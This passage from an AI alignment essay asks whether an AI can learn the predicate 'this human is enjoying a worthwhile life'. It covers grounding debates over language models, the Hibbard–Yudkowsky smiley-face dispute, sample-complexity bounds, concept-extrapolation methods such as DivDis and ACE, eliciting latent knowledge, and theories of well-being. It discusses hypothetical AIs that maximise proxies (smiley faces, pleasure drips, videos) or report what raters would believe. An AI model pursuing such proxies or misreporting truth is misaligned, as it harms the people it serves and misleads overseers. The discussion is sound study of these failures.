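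*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) develops a similar idea into a full audit. To judge whether a robot understands "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", an evaluator must state which kitchen the test uses, what sort of meaning it tests, which disturbances (such as typing errors or dim light) the robot should cope with, and which other kitchens the result should hold for. Errors should grow gradually as the disturbances get worse. The evaluator must also check whether the robot's internal states became what they are *because* they led to success, which a correlation alone can't show.

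### No thermometer for a worthwhile life

For the target predicate, the inner variable is the number the AI calculates for W(h, t), and the outer variable is whether human h's life is actually worthwhile at time t. To estimate the mutual information between them, we would need both values for many people. A thermometer measures the outer variable for temperature, but no instrument measures it for W.

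Part of the reason is that W depends on how life feels. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) points out that we can observe what people do but not what they feel. He adds that even if an all-knowing deity told us which beings have feelings, we still wouldn't know how or why they have them. That is a serious problem for a science of consciousness, but such a deity would still be very useful to a designer checking an AI, because it could supply the missing information about feelings.

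Without one, designers have to anchor W to something they can measure. The obvious candidates are what people say about their lives, what they choose, and what happens in their brains. Suppose a scanner could measure pleasure perfectly.

| Person | Self-report | Choices | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired parent after a terrible night | depends on the hour and the question | keeps her life as it is | little pleasure |
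| Man on the drip | life is wonderful | stays on the drip | intense pleasure |
| Man whose family lies to him | life is good | stays with his family | as much pleasure as if they were honest |

In self-reports, people can weigh everything that matters to them, including things no researcher thought of. But their answers depend on mood, politeness, fear and the wording of the question. Choices are harder to fake because people have to give something up to make them, but people often stay in bad jobs and bad marriages because they can't afford to leave. Brain activity is even harder to fake. However, scientists need people's reports to find out which activity goes with pleasure, so errors in the reports can carry over into how they interpret the scans.

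Scientists developed thermometers by starting from the unreliable feeling of heat and improving on it, and brain measures might one day improve on self-reports in the same way. But nobody minded when physicists replaced the feeling of heat with a different quantity. If scientists replaced "worthwhile" with a quantity that was easier to measure, they might lose what people wanted to promote.

A further problem is that the man on the drip scores high on all three measures, yet most people would say that his life is not worthwhile. Just as temperature best explains why a mercury thermometer and an electrical one agree, pleasure, rather than a worthwhile life, best explains why the three measures agree about him.

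If the AI's value X depends only on these three readings R, it also can't carry more information about x than they do:

I(X; x) ≤ I(R; x)

A second man could be just like the deceived one, except that his family is honest. The AI's readings would be identical for both men, so it would have to give them the same score. It could distinguish them if it also read their families' messages, but it would first need the information that lies like these are relevant to W. Designers could supply that information with a sentence in a list of logical constraints. The AI therefore needs both contact with the world and constraints on meaning to tell these two men apart.

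Armstrong's own example of an evaluative variable is being a good human being. He thinks this variable is well defined across many environments, provided that humans stay close to what they are now, because we can check whether someone is kind, considerate, loyal and so on. It would be much more complicated than temperature, though. He also warns against blaming an agent for misunderstanding a concept in situations where the concept is ambiguous. If the deceived man's case has no settled answer, then we shouldn't blame an AI for misunderstanding W in that case either.

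### What "gavagai" means

Quine invented the word "gavagai" for an argument that observation can never settle what a foreign word means. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The speaker could mean "rabbit", which seems the natural translation, but could also mean food, a coming storm that rabbits are supposed to foretell, or "undetached rabbit-part", a piece of rabbit still attached to the rest.

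Armstrong replies that most of these are ordinary, testable hypotheses. Let G be the symbol in the speaker's brain that becomes active when she says "gavagai". Once we have observed enough rabbits and storms, we will find that G predicts one better than the other.

Undetached rabbit-parts are a harder case, because they are present whenever a rabbit is. Armstrong treats G as a symbol for both, just as the network's output stood for both "cat" and "black". He counts the two meanings as synonyms if no situation the speaker would ever meet could separate them. Someone could perhaps invent a bizarre situation that did, but we wouldn't know whether the speaker's reaction revealed what she had meant all along or extended the word to a new case. We might also look for separate symbols in her brain for "part of an animal" and "undetached", and check whether they become active along with G. That would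 show how her concepts connect to each other, but it wouldn't change how G connects to rabbits.

This is a good reply for an engineer, but it changes Quine's question. Quine asked which of several meanings is right, and Armstrong answers that the choice doesn't matter if it doesn't affect any prediction in the chosen environments. Whether it is safe to ignore the choice depends on the rival meaning. Confusing rabbits with undetached rabbit-parts is harmless for most purposes, because nobody can produce a rabbit without them. Confusing W with its near-copy about rewritten memories is riskier, because somebody might build the machine that would create cases where they differ.

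Even a harmless rival interpretation, such as taking "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit-part", causes trouble once a system starts counting. Three rabbits have twelve undetached feet, so a machine designed to maximize the number of undetached rabbit-parts might favor rabbits with extra legs. An AI that promotes worthwhile lives must know what counts as *one* life, and it can't learn this just by detecting that a worthwhile life is present.

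### Meeting many properties at once

According to causal theories of reference, a word gets its meaning from contact with examples. Somebody meets an animal and calls it a rabbit, and the word then applies to things of the same kind. But the animal is also a mammal, a brown thing, a source of food and a pest. The speaker meets all of these at once, so the causal connection alone doesn't determine which of them the word names. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to meet the animal *as* a rabbit for the word to mean "rabbit".

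W has the same problem. As the footage of Ana showed, an AI's symbol could attach to her smile, her income or her mood. It could also attach to something between her and the machine, such as a pattern of pixels, just as the thermostat's variable attached to the current in its wire.

Children face this problem too and usually solve it. One explanation is that they form concepts before they learn the words for them. A commenter on *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* gives the example of a child who sees several teddy bears, forms a concept of them, and only later learns what they are called. This works well for teddy bears, which look alike and each move as a unit. It is less clear that a child would form the concept of a worthwhile life without help, since few of its features are visible and many take years to appear.

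Children also tend to assume that a new word names something they don't yet have a word for. This habit, called mutual exclusivity, could help with W, because a learner who already had words for smiling, being rich and being healthy would guess that "worthwhile" means something else. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) compares studies of the habit and finds that it can emerge in models that connect words with pictures or other referents, but not in models trained only on text. Even advanced vision-language models show it only weakly. The studies also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the referents are the cause.

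Another solution appeals to a state's function. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but biologists say their function is to pump because pumping helped animals survive. If brain states also have functions, a state might represent rabbits rather than brown things because responding to rabbits made it useful. This helps only if some rabbits aren't brown or some brown things aren't rabbits during selection. Otherwise, a detector for brown things is just as useful as one for rabbits.

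### Do language models refer to anything?

Language models have brought these theories into a current dispute, because a model trained only on text has never encountered a rabbit. Harnad still thinks that understanding requires contact through the senses. He distinguishes a test in which a machine only has to converse like a human from a harder one in which it must also act in the world as a human does, and connect its words to the things it sees and handles. Searle could run a conversation program by hand without understanding Chinese. His argument doesn't extend to a robot that passes the harder test, because seeing and grasping are not computations that he could carry out on paper.

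In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a 2025 exchange with a chatbot, Harnad describes language models as ungrounded tools, like dictionaries, for users who are grounded themselves. He doesn't think that adding one to a robot would help much unless the robot had learned its basic categories from the bottom up, by interacting with the things in them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can be enough for a system's internal states to refer to things in the world. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved it because carrying that information was useful.

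For the information condition, they point out that people wrote the text while living in the world, so their writing carries information about it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. For the selection condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. When this training rewards true answers, it preserves internal states that help produce them, and which answers are true depends on the world. Training on prediction alone might sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model only on records of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal map of the board. When the researchers changed a piece on this map, the model's predictions changed to match.

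So a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If engineers attach an already trained language model to a robot, the model's states don't refer to anything new, because training didn't select them for success in moving objects. This doesn't apply to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and movement together. This view conflicts with Harnad's, since he regards anything short of fully human performance as a fragment.

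Critics have focused on the history of selection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that such theories gained their credibility from cases of animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and any connection with the world comes from the human raters. Quigley and Maynard similarly find that language models have not been selected for success at tasks in the world, although the models' words correlate well with human usage.

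In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some internal state of a model tracks a feature of the world, this tracking depends on the humans who wrote the training text, so the model only borrows their grounding. They argue that a model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France. In their view, neither cameras nor a robot body would change this, because a photograph is another representation that humans made and a robot only processes data from its sensors.

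The argument about robots seems too strong. Human brains also work on signals from sense organs, so processing such signals can't by itself prevent contact with the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that humans have *experience*, but this turns a dispute about reference into one about consciousness. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), disputes over what language models can do come from deep disagreements about language and cognition, and this dispute seems to be an example.

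Both sides agree that a text-trained model is connected to the world through people. They disagree mainly about whether to call this inherited connection the model's own. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position in between, holding that human practice remains the source of grounding, but that training turns the inherited relations into structures that affect what the model does and that researchers can detect and alter.

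Armstrong's definition doesn't require settling this, because it concerns only how well the model's variable predicts the thing, and where. It also shows that learning what a word means differs from applying it to a new case. Most of us learned the word "uranium" from other people, but we still need a Geiger counter or a laboratory to find out whether a particular rock contains any. Similarly, an AI might borrow the meaning of "worthwhile" from books and still not know whether a particular widow's life is worthwhile until she, or someone who knows her, supplies evidence.

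### A word for how life feels

W is a harder case than Paris or uranium for all these views. On Harnad's view, a robot that lived among people could learn to connect W with what they say and do. But he thinks grounding can neither explain feeling nor test for it, and he suspects that cognition may require the capacity to feel. If it does, an AI without feelings might use "worthwhile" as we do in familiar cases without having the concept.

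Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has a different difficulty. Raters can check a model's answer about uranium against the facts, but when it says whether somebody's life is worthwhile, they can only consult their own opinions and whatever that person has told them. Training would then preserve a state that tracks *what raters consider a worthwhile life*, which satisfies both conditions at least as well as W does. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's states might represent features that don't match any human concept, because its training differs so much from a human upbringing.

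Floridi and colleagues count a model's answer as sound if an ideally well-informed person could conclude everything it asserts from reliable sources. An Air Canada chatbot failed this standard when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The standard compares the model's answers with what people could conclude, not with the truth, and it allows those conclusions to contradict each other. So if reliable sources support both answers about the deceived man, the model may give either. And if people are all wrong about some kind of life, the model's answer can repeat their mistake and still be sound.

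Experiments give some idea of how much a model can learn about experience secondhand. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), researchers asked people how strongly they themselves experienced various things through their senses and bodies, but asked language models how strongly *human beings* experience them. The second question is the right one for W, because the AI is judging a human's life, not its own.

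*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) cites a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* finding that models without grounding recover the features of human concepts that don't involve the senses or movement, but not those that do. That may be fairly good news for learning W, which depends less than "rabbit" does on how things look or feel to the touch.

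*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a more worrying result about abstract words. When the researchers asked 21 models to rate words on a named dimension of experience, such as the senses, inner feelings or social life, the strongest models came close to the human ceiling, a correlation of about 0.92. When the models had to list a word's properties without such hints, the best model's correlation with human answers was only about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. An AI could therefore know that loneliness matters to a widow and still leave it out of its judgement unless somebody asks about it.

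## Can labelled examples single out the right predicate?

Designers could use supervised learning, showing an AI thousands of lives labelled as worthwhile or not and letting it find a rule that reproduces the labels. They wouldn't have to define "a worthwhile life", but they would have to find out which rule the AI had learned, because many different rules can reproduce the same labels.

### The argument about smiley faces

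Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed using labelled examples to teach simple machines to recognise happiness. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones. Besides recognising smiles, the machines would learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth. Hibbard preferred learning over written laws because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent lawyer would find loopholes. He also warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

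In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would meet such a machine's goal. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard thought the chapter misrepresented him. In the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed army experiment on neural networks and had assumed an incompetent version of the idea. He also said Yudkowsky had ignored a 2004 revision, in which machines would never stop learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what the machines learned. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) adds that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs an AI clever enough to control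 the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

The complaint about the revision was fair, because Hibbard had by then repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure it had to fail. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise the stronger version. Yudkowsky (2006) offered Hibbard a footnote but saw no relevant difference between the versions. In his view, the problem affects supervised learning in general, because nobody labels a molecular smiley face "not a smile" while the AI is too weak to make one, and by the time it can, it is too late to correct it.

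Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answers the charge of contradiction by distinguishing two abilities. Any AI can *discriminate* between a smiley face and a human face, because the pixels differ. To *classify* them, it must also decide whether both count as smiles, and the difference in pixels doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the training examples are human smiles labelled "yes", and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Two rules can fit all these examples but differ on whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. The correct rule is the one the designers want, but the AI may adopt the other because of how it generalises.

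A network can pass a test even though it has learned the wrong predicate. Yudkowsky gives the example of an army experiment, which he admits may never have happened. Researchers supposedly trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photos perfectly. When the Pentagon tried the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. Their test didn't reveal the mistake because the test photos had the same difference in weather.

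Hibbard's best reply, in a later email, was that people mostly agree about how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn to follow this consensus if its training rewards agreement. He accepted that some cases are ambiguous, but said that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human.

Hibbard was right about his example, since present AI models, trained on vast amounts of human writing, can easily say that a smiley face is not a happy person. Later work also undermined one part of Yudkowsky's post, which ridicules the idea of producing a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero far surpassed human players with a network that learned from games against itself, combined with a search through possible moves. But AlphaZero could label as many examples as it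 needed because the rules of chess determine who has won each new game, and no similar rules determine whether a new kind of life is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for cases on which people have not yet formed a consensus. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. An AI that had learned from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not work out whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece had life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not influence the labels. Labels for W would have the same gap wherever a new technology, such as a machine that rewrites memories, raised questions people had never had to consider.

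### How many examples would be enough?

Labelled examples alone can't single out a predicate unless they cover every kind of case. In Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, a learner must learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind each have two possible values, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. A predicate can include or exclude each kind, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 predicates. After the learner has seen labels for 23 kinds of day, two predicates still fit the labels, and they disagree about the 24th kind.

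Suppose we describe lives by forty yes-or-no features, such as whether the person has friends or is in pain. There are then 2^40 kinds of life, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) possible predicates. If people correctly label a billion different kinds, the number of predicates that still fit is

2^(2^40 − 1,000,000,000)

Exactly half of the predicates that fit the labelled examples apply to any given unlabelled kind of life, because each predicate can be paired with another that differs only on that kind. So a learner that treats all these predicates equally learns nothing from the examples about unlabelled kinds of life. To learn about those, it must favour some predicates over others before it sees any examples.

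The tennis learner could consider only rules that require particular values for some features and ignore the others, such as "sunny and warm". That leaves 109 predicates, including one that rejects every day. Adding water temperature as a fifth feature raises the number to 325, but nine examples could be enough to find the right one if each example ruled out about half of those remaining. But such a learner can't represent "sunny or warm", so it will never find the right rule if that is what makes a good day for tennis.

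A less restrictive preference is to consider every predicate with a description K bits long, of which there are at most 2^K. Suppose the right predicate is among them, and the learner gets m correctly labelled examples drawn at random from some population of cases. The learner picks any K-bit predicate that fits all the examples.

Call a predicate bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the population. A bad predicate fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The probability that *any* bad predicate fits them all is therefore no more than

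2^K × exp(−εm)

To keep this at or below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For K = 10,000 (about 200 words of English in ordinary computer text) and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to (6,931 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 694,000 examples. A large company could collect that many. With at least 99% probability, the learned predicate would then be right about at least 99% of the population. Armstrong's complexity prior is similar, but it favours short descriptions without excluding long ones.

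This guarantee limits how many people the predicate is wrong about, but not which people. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million, and the errors could all fall on the same sort of person. If one person in a million lived on a permanent pleasure drip, a predicate could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about 99.9999% of the population. The near-copy of W would make no errors at all, because the population contains nobody whose memories a machine has rewritten.

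The guarantee also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the examples. An AI that searches for lives with the highest possible score will produce cases very unlike a random sample of existing lives, and collecting more examples of ordinary lives wouldn't fix this.

### Happy people or videos of happy people?

Armstrong's example from 2022 is an AI that learns from videos, with high reward for those of happy people and low reward for those of sad people. It could conclude that the designers want either happy people or videos of happy people. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that the video interpretation always fits best because the AI received rewards for videos. But he thinks the happy-people interpretation comes next, far ahead of share prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons, since an AI with a good model of the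 world already represents people and their moods. If he is right, designers who ruled out the video interpretation would be left with something close to what they wanted. Armstrong describes this as a strong belief that he has not proved.

He also suggested that the AI need not choose. It could pursue both goals, with diminishing returns for each. Suppose that one unit of resources makes either one person happy or a thousand videos. An AI that simply adds up happy people and videos will spend everything on videos. But suppose it gives the first goal a weight p and maximises

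p × ln(happy people) + (1 − p) × ln(videos)

The AI then spends a share p of its resources on people, however little each video takes to make. With equal weights, it spends half its resources on pointless videos but still uses the other half to make people happy.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that although this might work with two hypotheses, a realistic AI would have exponentially many, so the weight on happy people would be exponentially small. If p were one in a billion, people would get a billionth of the resources. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that there would also be exponentially many versions of the "happy people" hypothesis, and that their combined weight is what matters.

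Who is correct depends on how many details a hypothesis must get right to produce a good outcome for people. Suppose the hypotheses differ in n yes-or-no details and every combination has equal weight. If only three details matter, the hypotheses that get them right have one eighth of the total weight, however large n is. If all n matter, the share is 1/2^n, or about one in a billion for n = 30. A preference for simple or natural hypotheses would change these numbers, perhaps a great deal.

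W seems to have more than three important details. Each of the ten sentences about worthwhile lives ruled out a rival hypothesis that could go badly wrong, and an AI using a hypothesis that got nine of them right could still put everyone on a drip. Some readers of Armstrong's proposal suggested favouring hypotheses on which people's states of mind explain what the videos show. That would help rule out hypotheses that are only about videos, but not those that count the man on the drip as enjoying a worthwhile life, because he has a state of mind too.

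### Learning several rules at once

Ambiguous labels already cause practical problems. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung also have the thin drain doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Language models take similar shortcuts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers selected 4,038 restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The model learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it contained the word "ambiance".

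A few exceptions among the labelled examples make the problem much easier. Waterbirds, a standard test, uses pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) presents a way to identify the exceptions without needing them to be marked. A trained network handles most pictures with one shared rule, such as "water means water bird", but fits the exceptions individually, so small changes to those pictures are more likely to change its answers. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. Full information about the backgrounds would have raised it to 85.8%.

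This method finds nothing if there are no exceptions, as with the black cats and white dogs. Lee and colleagues designed another method, DivDis, for that situation. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis trains two classifiers, which share most of one network, to label these pictures correctly while giving statistically independent answers on unlabelled pictures that include cows on sand. One classifier may then learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. A person labels some of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree, and the designers keep the classifier that does better.

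Lee and colleagues trained the classifiers to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a classifier can always contradict another while using exactly the same features. They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled bird had a matching background. It reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two classifiers trained in the ordinary way. With four labels from the new pictures, it beat two other methods that used 128 labels.

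*Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents D-BAT, a method that trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible on new data.

Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, built a test closer to the case of the happy videos. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". An algorithm must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, and a person can then choose between them by labelling a single mismatched picture.

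The fewer mismatched pictures a method needs, the better. A method that learned only to read the words would get all of them right and half the expressions right by guessing, for an average of 75%, so a score at or below that shows little. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. One reader pointed out that cropping the pictures would separate the faces from the words. The company considered this cheating, because the person cropping them would already know which features mattered.

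*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. Its method, ACE, finds the new cases on which the classifiers disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those cases. If one classifier gives a cow on sand a 60% chance of being a cow and the other gives it 45%, training pushes the first towards 100% and the second towards 0%. The classifiers can still agree on all other cases.

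The methods make different assumptions about how often the competing features come apart in the new data.

| Method | What it asks of the classifiers on new data | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | independent answers | features disagree in about half the cases |
| D-BAT | as much disagreement as possible | features disagree in every case |
| ACE | confident disagreement on selected cases | features disagree in at least a chosen share of cases |

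Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six sets of pictures and text, varying the true rate of disagreement between features from 10% to 100%. ACE did best at 10% when they set its minimum to 10%, and best at 50% and above when they set the minimum to 50%. With the 50% minimum, it did badly at lower true rates. Designers therefore need a rough idea of how often the features disagree, although the researchers could often estimate this from how well ACE fitted unlabelled data. They also warn that the classifiers may disagree about an irrelevant feature.

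Even simple pictures contain more features than people notice. Armstrong describes a task in which every picture labelled "zero" shows one zero above another, and every picture labelled "one" shows a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero or hundreds of other fragments would distinguish the labelled pictures just as well. The unlabelled pictures determine which features matter. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, whereas if they show digits made from mismatched halves, it is between left and right.

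Another approach, from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), assumes that a model already trained on a broad range of text will assign a low probability to an accidental pattern in new training data. Such a model would consider it unlikely that everyone with a worthwhile life wore a red hat. It would consider it much more likely that they all had friends or felt a lot of pleasure, so this approach is probably better at ruling out arbitrary rivals to W than plausible ones.

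To use DivDis or ACE on W, designers would need unlabelled lives in which the rival predicates disagree. Ordinary records include many tired parents, whose lives can be worthwhile without being pleasant, but very few people on permanent drips and nobody with machine-rewritten memories. Aligned AI eventually aims to develop a method that can detect an ambiguity from a single picture, or even from one that the system only predicts. An AI that could do this for lives might imagine someone with rewritten memories and ask people about the case before anyone built the machine.

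### The truth or what people would believe?

The sample bound depends on every label being correct, but raters who interview people and label their lives can make mistakes. An AI trained on their labels could learn to report whether a life is worthwhile, or whether a rater would believe that it is. These rules agree whenever the raters are right. When a widow hides her misery well enough to fool her interviewer, the label matches only the rule about belief. The rule about belief therefore fits the labels at least as well as the rule about truth, and more labels from the same raters can't reverse this. Removing every doubtful case from the training data would at best make the two rules fit equally well.

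Alignment researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the task of getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what people would believe. Their usual example is a diamond in a vault with a security camera. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing photograph, a guard watching the camera would believe the diamond is still there, so a model that reports what the guard would believe gives a different answer from one that reports the truth.

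Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two tasks of this kind, one about a diamond in a vault and one about written stories. The measurements were always accurate in the labelled cases, but in the unlabelled cases about 10% of the apparently good outcomes were fakes. On the vault task, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at ranking real successes above fakes. On the stories, it clearly beat the baseline methods but not the best one. ACE didn't use the measurements from the unlabelled cases, so it might still work against a deceiver who never left signs of a failed attempt.

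This is encouraging, but the researchers gave ACE the helpful information that the truth was "no" whenever the two rules disagreed. This held because nobody in these tasks tampered with the measurements when the outcome was good. But raters of human lives can be wrong in both directions. They might take the widow's smile at face value, or interview the tired parent after a terrible night and conclude that her life is not worthwhile.

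A cautious AI could answer yes only when every rule that fits its labels gives that answer, then add each new answer to its labels and repeat. A comment under *Implications of automated ontology identification* explains why the AI can't, in general, keep safely settling new cases this way until none are left. Two situations could have the same labelled cases and background information but different right answers about a new case. An AI with only this information must give the same answer in both, so if it must never wrongly answer yes, it has to answer no.

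The widow is such a case if her interview would have gone the same way had she really been content. A cautious AI would then have to answer "no" for her and for every contented person who gives the same answers. If it treated each "no" as a life that needed fixing, it could do a lot of harm, so it would need a separate "I can't tell" answer.

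## Do people mean one thing by a worthwhile life?

The widow's life is hard to judge because she hides the evidence, but people will disagree about whether the man whose family lies to him has a worthwhile life even if we stipulate everything he feels and wants and everything his family says behind his back. If "a worthwhile life" has no single meaning, an AI could know all the facts about him and still have no right answer to learn.

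### Unclear borders in every word

"Human" is the clearest part of "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life", although people disagree about whether it covers embryos, patients who will never wake up and software copies of people. Even among clear cases of humans, the standard for a good life might vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the most common view is that one account of well-being fits everybody, but some philosophers propose one for adults and another for children.

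"Enjoying" can mean feeling pleasure, as in "she is enjoying the party", or having something good, as in "she enjoys excellent health". Only the second meaning fits the earlier constraint about sleep, since a sleeper can enjoy excellent health but not a party.

"Worthwhile" can mean good for the person or good in general. A surgeon who hates every working day may do enormous good and still have a life that is bad for her. G. E. Moore rejected this distinction in 1903, arguing that when I call pleasure good *for me*, I can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moore assumes what he is trying to prove, that "good" is the only notion we need.

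"Life" can mean a whole life or how things are going now. Suppose one person's well-being in four successive periods is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another's is 8, 6, 4 and 2. The totals are equal, but some philosophers think the improving life is better. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, assumes that only the well-being of a whole life is worth promoting for its own sake. W(h, t) includes a time, so it can't be about the whole life alone. If people with worthwhile lives can have terrible weeks, it can't be about an instant either.

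"Enjoying", "worthwhile" and "life" each have two meanings, so the sentence has eight readings. A designer can stipulate which one is meant. For W, the sensible choice is to read "enjoying" as having something good, "worthwhile" as good for the person, and "life" as the months or years around t. But people who accept these choices still disagree about which lives are good for the people who live them.

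### Pleasure, desires and lists

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, only pleasure is good for us and only pain is bad for us. Jeremy Bentham measured both by intensity and duration, which suggests this formula:

well-being = sum of (intensity × duration) for all pleasures − the same sum for all pains

*Hedonism* (2015) argues that this version is false if we take "pain" literally. Nausea and an itch you can't scratch are bad for you, but they aren't pains. The paper replaces this version with a broader one, on which all and only positive experiences are good for us, and all and only negative ones are bad.

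The best reason to be a hedonist is the thought that nothing can make your life better or worse without affecting your experience. Suppose your brother has moved to Australia and you can't contact each other. Today he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns that he is dying and then learns that doctors can cure him. It seems odd to claim that your well-being rose and fell while you noticed nothing. Bramble adds that if fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could benefit them after they died. But Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his lonely and desperate life a fortunate one. This argument won't persuade philosophers who think that events after death can benefit us.

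According to desire theories, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. The thing you want has to actually happen, but you don't have to feel satisfied or even find out. These theories judge each life by the person's own priorities, so they easily explain why a monk and a racing driver can both live well. Economists also like them because people's choices are evidence of what they want, whereas pleasure is hard to measure.

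It is hard to decide which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you want it intensely every morning. You can always get it, and it costs nothing. If fulfilling more desires always made a life better, addiction would improve your life, because it would add 365 fulfilled desires a year. We can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to desires about your life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what other lives are like. So we might count only the desires that people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Even this version faces a difficult case, John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

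Anyone who thinks she is wasting her life may prefer an objective list theory. On this view, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Its main attraction is that we seem to want things because we think they are good, not the other way round. We want to write a great novel, for example, because we think it would be a good thing to do. Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can benefit a person who neither likes it nor wants it. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting friendship or knowledge as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

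Some disputes between these theories make no difference to W. A hedonist and a desire theorist might agree that only pleasant experiences are good for us, but disagree about whether they are good because they are pleasant or because we want them. W would then apply to the same lives on both theories. An AI needs to settle a dispute about well-being only if the answer affects which lives count as worthwhile, or how worthwhile they are.

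### Five lives

In Robert Nozick's famous thought experiment, an "experience machine" can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. It never breaks down, and once inside you don't know you are on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

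The table compares a life on the machine with four others. It assumes that the painter cares about her art more than anything else, and that the mathematician is content but has no friends.

| Life | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker with good friends, work she likes and mostly cheerful days | worthwhile | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| A prisoner in constant agony who wants only to be free of it | not worthwhile | not worthwhile | not worthwhile |
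| A would-be novelist on the experience machine | worthwhile | not worthwhile | not worthwhile |
| A miserable painter who creates the great work she hoped for | not worthwhile | worthwhile | worthwhile, if achievement counts for enough |
| A mathematician who happily counts blades of grass | worthwhile | worthwhile | not worthwhile |

Taking a vote among the theories wouldn't help. There are many possible lists, and if we counted each one as a separate theory, list theories would win every vote.

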